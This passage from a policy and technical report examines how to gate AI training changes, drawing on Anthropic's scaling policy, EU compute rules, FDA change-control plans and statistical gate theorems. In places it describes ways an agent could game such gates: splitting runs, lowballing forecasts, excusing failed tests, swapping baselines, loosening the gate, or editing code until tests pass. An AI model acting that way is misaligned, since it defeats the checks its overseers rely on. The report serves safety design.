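| 2024–25 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Comprehensive assessment |
| 3.4 (2026) | Three to six months since the last risk report | New risk report |
| 3.4 (2026) | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model | Published analysis of that model's risks |
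| 3.4 (2026) | Finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Published analysis within 30 days |

The policy does not define "significantly more capable". Anthropic decides whether a model meets that description by comparing it with all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model in internal use, the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model qualifies, not when its staff began using it. A slow or mistaken judgement therefore delays the analysis, though the next regular report limits the delay for released models.

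One provision, which leaves less to judgement, requires regular reports to cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever its scores. A model that proposed and tested training changes on that scale without supervision would qualify. But a change to the training pipeline, even one that rewrites the reward function, triggers nothing unless the resulting model meets one of the conditions.

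The consequences of a trigger have changed too. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current triggers require Anthropic to publish an analysis but do not automatically pause development. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

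A trigger based on judgement also depends on the evidence behind the judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, and asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before models improve.

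### What effective compute measures

Although its name suggests an input, effective compute depends on how well the trained model performs. Let *C*₀ be the compute used to train the baseline model. The developer estimates how performance improves when it trains larger models with the same methods, then finds the compute *C*′ at which those old methods would match the new model. The rise in effective compute is

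*K* = *C*′/*C*₀.

Suppose that with the old methods, the part of the prediction error that training can remove is proportional to *C* to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute then reduces that error by 3.4%, and quadrupling it by 6.7%. An agent proposes a better optimiser, and the developer uses it to train a new model with twice the baseline's compute. If the error falls by 6.7%, *K* is 4 and the old trigger applies. The extra compute and the optimiser each contribute a factor of 2 to *K*.

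Counting operations alone would miss the optimiser's contribution. The count could even fall as the training pipeline improves, as with the autoresearch edits that let a model match GPT-2 with less training.

Effective compute is therefore closer to an outcome-defined bound than an input-defined one. It is a result converted into units of input, so the developer can't measure it before training. It also depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets on subjects such as coding and science, and described the method as an open research question. A weighted average can hide a much larger rise in one hazardous subject.

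The old rule compared each new model with the last *assessed* model, which was a strength because the baseline stayed fixed between assessments. Three successive changes that each multiply effective compute by 1.8 multiply it by about 5.8 in total, so the third triggers an assessment even though no single change would have.

### One third of the original compute

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That test is defined by outcomes, but the Commission also gave an indicator defined by inputs, which is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

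The guidelines express compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff is one third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers often keep the original figure secret, so a company may not know it. If the company can't estimate it either, it uses one third of the threshold for the model's class. That threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

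The table applies these rules to a modification that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the company knows about the original | Line, in FLOP | The modification |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Above |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | Above |

The first two rows could describe the same model. If two companies made the same change to it, the one that knew the original compute would fall below the threshold and the one that didn't would be above it. The fallback value is cautious for a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the gap between it and the value based on the real figure widens as models grow. This also gives a company a reason to ask the original developer for the real figure.

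With the one-third line, a company can work out its position before training starts, without agreeing with anyone on how to test for generality. But the line can be wrong in both directions. A company might cross it by using 40% of the original compute to teach a model Finnish and Estonian, with little effect on the model's risks. Below the line, the legal test still applies in principle, since the one-third figure is only an indicator, but a company that uses little compute has little reason to check whether its changes meet that test.

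The criterion does not apply to a developer's changes to its own model. The guidelines treat a provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an agent working inside the original laboratory could exceed one third of the compute without creating a new provider. For that agent, the rule only illustrates how an input limit would work. The AI Act separately covers changes that a provider has determined in advance, and those provisions belong with the rules for medical devices.

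### Small runs and repeated runs

Fine-tuning usually falls far below a third. A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose someone fine-tunes it once on 6,000 examples, the size of the insecure-code dataset that produced emergent misalignment, with 500 tokens in each. That takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the one-third line is more than five million times higher.

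A compute threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover nearly every harmless fine-tuning job, as would a similarly low cap on the number of examples. Compute is a better guide to how much general ability a run could add than to whether it makes the model less safe. For example, training a model to stop refusing can take very little training because the model already has the knowledge it was refusing to share.

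A company can also keep a larger modification below the line by dividing it into several runs. The guidelines refer to the compute used for the modification but leave open whether successive modifications count together. The answer greatly affects how much compute a company can add without crossing the line. The table gives the maximum for five runs, as a multiple of the original training compute.

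| Rule | Most that five runs can add |
|---|---|
| Add all the runs together | 0.33 |
| Compare each run separately with the original training | 1.67 |
| Compare each run with all the training before it | 3.21 |

The last row comes from (4/3)⁵ − 1, because each run may be up to a third of the total so far, and each accepted run increases that total. A baseline that follows the latest version is therefore even looser here than one that ignores earlier runs.

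The splitting can be unintentional. An agent that tends to run short experiments, or has to request computing time in small amounts, will produce many modifications. Several companies can also fine-tune a model in turn, each starting from the previous one's version. If regulators look at each company separately, the final model may have changed greatly without any of them becoming its provider.

Within one laboratory, the developer can limit the total compute used on a model and its descendants since the last full assessment, just as it can limit the total of small losses in test scores. The compute total should include discarded branches if their data or weights went into the surviving model. For the rule to work across companies, each company would have to pass on a record of earlier modifications, and a missing record would have to count against the model.

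A running total still wouldn't account for better algorithms. If they triple what each operation achieves, a run at 30% of the original compute does as much as a run at 90% would have done with the old methods. A threshold measured in operations therefore permits larger capability changes as algorithms improve, unless someone lowers it.

### When AI doubles the pace of research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold that concerns AI research, which the company can reach in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier pace, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

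Doubling the pace of progress here means making two normal years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms bring another threefold gain, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' gains multiply, so the doubled pace gives a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in one year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

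Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to run about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers' labour would have to speed up by more than that, because new algorithms also require experiments, and experiments need compute that AI assistance doesn't supply. If labour and compute matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of *a* takes a labour speedup of *a*², or a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up.

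On this model, researchers' productivity must rise a long way before overall progress doubles, so a rise in productivity could serve as an early warning. However, productivity is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but people can't reliably judge how long their work would have taken without help.

Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define and revised it twice in 2026. In July it decided that the threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace constant. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The decision makes sense for that purpose, but it means that agents could be making most of a laboratory's training decisions without the threshold being met.

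### Declaring the threshold met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had not observed the doubling in its current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it believed this model had not met the threshold, but warned that the assessment was uncertain.

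The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

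METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that Anthropic's combined benchmark score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

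METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the 80% figure may not hold for messier work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

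An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether progress has doubled, even after a year of data. The delay comes from the arithmetic of trends. If each model's score scatters around the trend with standard deviation *σ*, and the company measures models at times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the standard error of the estimated growth rate is

*σ*/√(Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²),

where *t̄* is the average time. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, *σ* is 3 points, and the company measures a new model every two months. The true rate then doubles to 30. After six months and four models, a typical 95% interval runs from 14 to 46 points a year, which still includes the old rate. After a year and seven models it runs from 23 to 37. The company can now be confident that progress has sped up, but it has already made two ordinary years of progress, and it still can't show that the rate has fully doubled.

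In an October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact, and in a November filing it added that this had already happened. A trigger that includes expected effects lets the company act before the trend is clear.

### Forecasts as triggers

A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redactions included forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic made a cautious decision, but they can't tell whether it should have done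 so six months earlier.

Under the policy, once Anthropic declares the threshold met, it plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for training processes or data that conflict with its published principles for Claude. This would be a useful check on agents' changes to a training pipeline, and it doesn't require first proving that progress has doubled.

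It is less clear whether outside review is now required. The policy requires it for a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of its expected progress, but not for Mythos 5.2, so a strict reader could argue that no current model triggers the review. A developer that counts expected progress toward a threshold should also state which duties begin at once and which begin only when a particular model crosses it.

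Anthropic then went further than these duties. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A release pause limits public exposure to a new model, but it does not by itself stop the company from using that model to develop the next one, which is the activity the research threshold concerns.

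Forecasts could also work on the scale of a single training change. The developer trains small models with the proposed change, predicts its effect on the large model and adds a margin for error. If *f* is the predicted rise in a hazardous-capability score, *m* the margin and *t* the tolerance, the change goes to a person before full training when

*f* + *m* > *t*.

If the predicted rise is 1.2 points, the margin is 1 point and the tolerance is 2 points, the change needs review because the prediction plus the margin is 2.2 points, even though the prediction alone is within tolerance. The developer can set the margin from past errors if someone records each forecast before training and compares it with the result. The agent that proposed the change shouldn't produce the forecast, because low forecasts would get its proposals through more easily. Changes unlike any in the record need review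 whatever the forecast, since past errors give little idea of how wrong that forecast could be.

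## Pre-authorised changes to medical AI

American law lets the maker of a medical AI device get a training change approved before training the new version. The company submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device, listing the changes it wants to make and the tests that each changed version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release a listed change without going back to the regulator, provided the changed version passes its tests. The plan is therefore a change envelope that combines an input-defined bound (the list of changes) with an outcome-defined bound (the tests).

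Change plans remain optional, but without one, each significant change to an authorised device normally needs its own application. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,678 devices of all kinds that had gone through the FDA's strictest approval route by the end of 2024. Their makers had filed 53,315 supplementary applications for changes, or about 32 per device. The FDA proposed change plans for AI in 2019, and Congress gave them a statutory basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

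### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. A description of modifications lists the planned changes, a modification protocol explains how the company will develop, test and release them, and an impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks. An earlier final version of the guidance, published under the same title in 2024, gives the details. The guidance isn't binding, but if a company departs from an authorised plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or its sale stopped.

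The FDA recommends that the plan list a few specific changes that the company can test. A company might retrain the model on new data to improve its accuracy, let the device accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The plan should state whether people or software will carry out each change, and the FDA suggests limiting the range of automatic changes. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, the medical purpose for which the FDA authorised it.

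The modification protocol has four elements. Under data management, the company explains how it will collect new data and keep the test data away from the people developing the model. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The company also has to justify its reference standard, the method used to determine the right answer for each case. Under retraining, the company specifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.

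Performance evaluation covers the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance. The company compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Update procedures cover how the company will release the change, tell users about it and monitor the results, and whether it can restore the old version.

A table then links each change to its methods. The FDA gives this sample, in which each letter stands for a method described elsewhere in the plan.

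| Change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | G | J |
| 2 | A | E | H | J |
| 3 | B | F | I | J |

All three changes share a release procedure, but each has its own retraining and evaluation methods. An empty cell in the table would mean that nobody had worked out how to test a change. An AI developer could use the same kind of table to make sure that tests written for a new learning rate aren't also used to approve a new reward function.

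If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the failure can't be resolved, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. It may retest if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. This exception is reasonable, but the company does the investigating. An AI agent could produce a plausible excuse for every failure within minutes, so a developer who copied the rule should have someone else approve each retest.

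The company can't rescue a failed change by loosening the criteria either, because changing the plan generally requires a new application.

### Updating a lung-scan classifier

Imvaria's Fibresolve is one of the few devices with published results from a change made under a plan. It analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before they use invasive tests. The FDA authorised it in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the original with version 2. Imvaria staff took part in the study.

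The update made one listed change, adding a second neural network that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can breathe out after a deep breath) as well as the scan. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1 instead. Imvaria trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one and tested both versions on a fixed set of 300 other patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

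The plan set limits on sensitivity, the share of IPF cases the software detects, and specificity, the share of other patients it correctly clears. Version 2 had to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, with a margin of 10 percentage points. If *s*₀ is the old score and *s*₁ the new one, version 2 passes when

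lower confidence limit of (*s*₁ − *s*₀) > −10 points.

Uncertainty therefore counts against the new version, because a small test gives a wide confidence interval whose lower end may fall below −10.

Version 2 passed. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% (95% confidence interval for the difference, −1.2 to +9.1 points), and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0% (−0.5 to +3.7). Both intervals include zero, so the test showed that the update did little or no harm but not that it helped. The published percentages imply that version 2 classified ten of the 300 patients differently from version 1, eight correctly and two incorrectly.

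The margin is open to question because Imvaria based it on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity, that was 31.0%, ten points below the estimate. With this method, testing the first version on fewer patients widens the interval and so loosens the margin. The fixed targets help, since a 10-point fall in specificity would have taken it to 76.6%, below the 80% that version 2 had to exceed.

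Using the same patients for both versions made the comparison more precise. But Imvaria had already used these patients to get version 1 authorised, and if it tests many later versions on them, it will begin to select versions that score well by chance, as autoresearch did. The FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also cite research in which a version of Fibresolve predicted deaths from lung disease. The FDA authorised the device for diagnosis, so marketing it to predict deaths would almost certainly need a new application, however accurate its predictions were.

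### What the list catches and what the tests catch

The FDA's guidance uses hypothetical devices to show what each of the two bounds covers. The table gives four of these cases, and its second row adds a case, not from the guidance, that applies the rule on failed criteria.

| Device | Proposed change | On the list? | Agreed tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retrain to reduce false alarms | Yes | Passed | Release |
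| Intensive-care monitor | Same retraining, but the monitor misses too many emergencies | Yes | Failed | No release |
| Intensive-care monitor | Claim to predict emergencies before they begin | No | None for prediction | New application |
| Feeding-tube checker | Also look for collapsed lungs | No | None for collapsed lungs | New application |
| Ventilator adviser | Retrain for one group of patients, using a different reference standard | Yes | Not carried out as agreed | New application |

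In the second case, the company retrains the model exactly as it listed, so only the tests can show that the new model will miss emergencies.

The feeding-tube checker shows why the list is needed too. The software examines chest X-rays for misplaced tubes. Its maker also trains it to find collapsed lungs, which it does with the same sensitivity and specificity. A gate that checked only those two numbers might accept the change. But missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a misplaced tube, and the FDA has never considered what error rate would be acceptable.

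In the ventilator case, the company changes how it decides which answers are correct. The results might look excellent, but they no longer measure what the FDA agreed to. Similarly, nanochat's scores from before and after it changed its validation text were not comparable.

### Accumulated changes and patient subgroups

In the impact assessment, the company compares each change on its own with the unmodified device, discusses how the changes affect one another, and describes the effect of making all of them. With five listed changes, that covers the five single changes and the full set. It leaves out 25 other combinations, and the device may run with one of them for years. The company still has to test each version before releasing it, but as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed, a harmful combination can pass tests that don't measure the harm.

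Comparing each new version with both the original and its predecessor limits gradual decline, but a series of small losses can still undo an earlier gain. The same is true of any gate with a fixed baseline. In an appendix, the FDA also asks how a company will show that a new version performs at least as well as "previously validated versions", which could prevent this if the company compares the new version with all of them.

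The law also guards against decline spreading to other products. Many devices reach the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version from before any changes under that plan. However, once a later application has cleared the modified device, other companies can use that version for comparison. In reviewing such an application, the FDA looks at the device's current performance but doesn't intend to reassess whether each change under the plan was adequate.

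A change to a device can harm a small group of patients while barely affecting its overall score. Suppose a device detects 80% of cases, and one case in ten occurs in a particular minority. If detection falls to 50% in that group and stays the same for everyone else, the overall figure drops by only 3 points, well within a margin like Imvaria's. The FDA asks companies which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate, but performance in small groups is hard to measure precisely. With 50 cases from the minority, the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 80% would extend about 11 points either way.

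Fibresolve had this difficulty because white patients made up 85.7% of its test set, leaving only 43 others. If IPF was as common among them as in the whole set, only about 12 had the disease. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup comparisons as exploratory, meant to reveal only gross inconsistencies. They found that both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases in patients with well-preserved lung function, so the update did not improve detection of the cases that are hardest to detect.

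A change can also cause trouble when every score improves, because doctors learn from experience when to trust a device, and an update can make that experience misleading. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses the case where a user can't tell why the same input now gives a different output. It proposes telling users only about changes above a set threshold of importance, because a notice for every small update would overwhelm them.

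### How many devices have plans

Most AI medical devices don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. Carvalho and colleagues found only 15 AI devices with plans among the 1,016 authorised in all years up to the end of 2024. The two counts conflict, perhaps because they rely on different public records. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a newer study in *JAMA Health Forum*, which also found that most manufacturers don't use plans and described this as a missed opportunity.

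The consultancy Innolitics' *PCCPs* reports that, besides updating AI models, companies have used plans to support new hardware, add genetic variants to laboratory tests, and revise the cutoffs in antibiotic resistance tests. These are mostly narrow changes that the company could foresee. The FDA encourages this by preferring a few specific changes. The scheme therefore provides limited evidence about AI agents, whose most valuable proposals may be ones that nobody anticipated.

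Outsiders can rarely check how a device performs for different patients. Public summaries reported the sex of the patients studied for 43.5% of the devices authorised in 2024, and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the plans because they define acceptable changes in advance, but judges the FDA's monitoring of devices in use to be weaker than its review before sale. This matters more for devices with a plan, because the FDA doesn't review their later versions before they reach patients.

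The guidance also sets no accuracy threshold for language models that judge the output of other models, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises a device, but doesn't specify what evidence a company needs when it has used a judge's scores to choose an update. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used judges, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen using a judge's scores.

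### The European rule

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a later change as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in that first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The same article exempts changes to a system that keeps learning after its release if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

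The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply after the change, so the European rule, like the FDA's, combines a list with a standard for results. The FDA requires a plan to keep the device within its intended use, but Article 3(23), read literally, would let a company plan a new purpose from the start if whoever carried out the first assessment accepted it.

The European rule is also much less detailed. Carvalho and colleagues complain that the Act leaves unclear what counts as substantial and gives no specific guidance on protocols for changing an algorithm. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's one-third compute criterion doesn't resolve this, because it applies to companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model.

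The European rule has no track record yet because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

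### A fixed use and an agreed measure

A medical device's intended use determines which tests are relevant. Fibresolve helps to diagnose one disease in adults with a certain kind of lung problem, so Imvaria knew which patients to test it on and which errors to count. Imvaria also had a trustworthy diagnosis for each case, made by a group of specialists, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients.

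A general-purpose model has no such fixed use. People ask the same model to write code, explain a contract and advise them on a divorce, and testing it on one of these tasks reveals little about the others. Testers can't draw a representative sample of users for purposes that people haven't thought of yet. There is often no agreed measure of quality either. Two competent judges may disagree about whether an answer on a divorce was good advice, and there is no equivalent of a tissue sample to settle the question.

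The company that makes the intensive-care monitor had retrained it to detect emergencies better, and the monitor unexpectedly became able to predict them. Under the FDA's rules, the company needs approval before it can market the monitor for prediction. When training gives a language model an unexpected ability, users can start using that ability the day the model is released. An envelope for a general-purpose model therefore has to include tests for new abilities, whereas a device maker can leave an untested ability off the label.

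*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* noted in April 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device and suggested that the agency may lack the tools to evaluate one.

Some parts of a training pipeline do have a fixed use. For example, a developer may filter the training data with a small classifier that removes documents about making weapons. Experts can label a sample of documents, and the developer can measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity against those labels. A plan much like Imvaria's could let an agent retrain the classifier, provided each new version met a minimum sensitivity and specificity on a locked test set. But the plan would limit only the classifier's errors, so the developer would still have to test what the large model learned from the documents that got through.

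## Mathematical results on gates for self-modifying systems

A change plan for a medical device depends on what the company and the FDA judge to be safe. Several recent papers instead prove theorems about gates for systems that keep proposing changes to themselves. Their models are far simpler than a frontier training pipeline, but their assumptions are explicit, so a developer can check which ones a real gate would break.

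### The Two-Gate rule

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) combines an outcome-defined bound with an input-defined one. Under the paper's Two-Gate rule, a change passes only if the new model makes clearly fewer errors on validation data and its design stays within a family of limited capacity.

Capacity here means the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A model class is the set of all functions that one design can compute with different weights. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class that labels every number above some threshold "yes" can label a single number either way, depending on the threshold. It can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so its VC dimension is 1. If the label depends instead on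 whether a polynomial of degree *d* is positive, the VC dimension is *d* + 1.

An agent that can redesign its model may reach many classes over time. By Theorem 1, some finite number of training examples is enough to get close to the best model in the union of all the classes the agent could reach, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if that union has a finite VC dimension. Capping the VC dimension of each class separately isn't enough. A class that contains a single model has a VC dimension of 0, but the union of a million such classes can have one as high as 19.

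Theorem 2 gives the rule itself. Let *R*(*h*) be the true error rate of model *h* and *R̂*(*h*) its error rate on *n* validation items. The developer fixes a family of models with a VC dimension of at most *K* before looking at the validation data. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the measured and true error rates then differ by at most *ε* for every model in the family, where, ignoring constants,

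*ε* ≈ √((*K* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*).

The gate accepts a change when the new model class lies inside the family and

*R̂*(new) ≤ *R̂*(old) − (2*ε* + *τ*).

Every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least *τ*. Chance can make the new model look better by at most *ε* and the old one look worse by at most *ε*, so a measured gain of 2*ε* + *τ* means a real gain of at least *τ*. Under the theorem, the final model is also close to the best in its class if there is enough training data. Because the bound *ε* holds for every model in the family at once, the developer can reuse the validation set for any number of changes. HarnessX could not safely reuse its tasks this way.

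A validation gain is not enough without the cap. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 items and the agent may use polynomials of any degree. A polynomial of degree 999 can match all 1,000 answers and be wrong almost everywhere else. An agent that repeatedly raises the degree and keeps each change that improves the score can push the measured error towards zero while the true error stays high. Wang and colleagues see the same pattern in a coding agent that edits its program until the visible tests pass.

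### How large a gain the rule requires

With 100,000 validation items, a capacity of 1,000 and a failure probability of 5%, *ε* is about 0.10. A change must therefore cut the measured error by more than 0.20, say from 30% to below 10%, before the gate can certify any real gain. With a million items and a capacity of 100, the required cut falls to about 0.02.

The rule also limits how many changes the gate can ever accept. If *R*\* is the lowest true error in the family and *h*₀ the first model, the limit is

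(*R*(*h*₀) − *R*\*)/*τ*.

If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10% and *τ* is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes. The required measured gain can lower this limit further. In the first case above, each change must lower the measured error by 22 points, so a model that starts at 30% can pass only once.

These figures would be far worse for a large language model, because the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. By the same rough formula, a network with a VC dimension of a billion would need about ten trillion validation items to reduce *ε* to 0.01. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often do much better on new data than such worst-case bounds imply, but a developer who relies on that has no guarantee.

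A list of permitted configurations can give a much smaller *ε*. If the developer fixes the training data and the random seed, each configuration produces one model. For a list of *N* models drawn up in advance, a standard bound with no unknown constants is

*ε* = √(ln(2*N*/*δ*)/(2*n*)).

For a million configurations and 100,000 validation items, *ε* is about 0.009, so a change needs a measured gain of about 0.019 plus *τ*. A narrow input-defined bound makes the outcome test more reliable by leaving the agent fewer ways to exploit luck in the validation set.

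### What the two gates leave out

The capacity cap limits a model's design, not what the model learns. Changing the depth, width or number of expert subnetworks alters the model class, but changing the learning rate, optimiser or training data doesn't. The cap would allow both the insecure-code dataset and the rank-1 adapters that caused emergent misalignment.

For settings that leave the class unchanged, Wang and colleagues prove a separate result that relies on an input-defined bound alone. Let *M* be the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, and *m* the number of training examples. Under certain smoothness conditions, the expected gap between true and training error is at most

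(2*LG*/*m*) × *M* × e^(*βM*),

where *L*, *G* and *β* describe how sharply the loss can change with the weights. If all three equal 1 and there are a million examples, the bound is about 0.000005 for *M* = 1 but 0.44 for *M* = 10, so it is useful only for short or gentle training. It also requires a schedule that doesn't depend on the training examples. An agent that reads the training log and then raises the learning rate, as in the first example of a proposal, may break that condition.

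The outcome test, like autoresearch's score, measures average error on a fixed distribution, which isn't the same as safety. If a developer counted harmful answers as errors, the theorem would cover the rate of harmful answers to prompts like those in the validation set. But users' prompts don't follow a fixed distribution, and people who want harmful answers search for prompts that produce them.

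With that definition, the rule would also reject any useful change that left the rate of harmful answers where it was. To allow a true rise of at most *t*, the gate could instead accept when

*R̂*(new) ≤ *R̂*(old) + *t* − 2*ε*.

If *t* and *ε* are both 1 percentage point, the measured rate has to fall by 1 point to prove that the true rate has risen by no more than 1 point.

### Protecting the gate

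The guarantee holds only if the gate itself doesn't change. An agent that seeks higher scores would benefit from a higher cap or a smaller margin, since more of its proposals would pass. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate immutable, having something outside the system enforce it, or requiring every change to the gate to pass a second gate. The second gate would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

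The proof does allow the gate to be tightened. Lowering the cap gives a smaller family, to which the original *ε* still applies, and raising the margin only makes the test for each change stricter. But a developer who chooses a larger family after seeing validation results can no longer rely on the old *ε* and needs new data or a method designed for reusing data. A practical rule would let the agent propose tighter settings but leave any loosening to a person.

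As in autoresearch, the protection has to cover the test data as well as the code. Here it must also cover the capacity calculation and the stored baseline, since an agent could otherwise swap in a worse baseline to make its next proposal look like a large improvement.

### Sorting a million changes

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares two gates for changes to a model's weights. One is a classifier that labels each change safe or unsafe. The other accepts only changes within a region already proved safe.

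Suppose the classifier gives each change a score and accepts those above a threshold. The scores of unsafe changes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of safe changes follow the same distribution shifted up by a separation Δ. Because the two distributions overlap, any threshold that lets safe changes through also lets some unsafe ones through.

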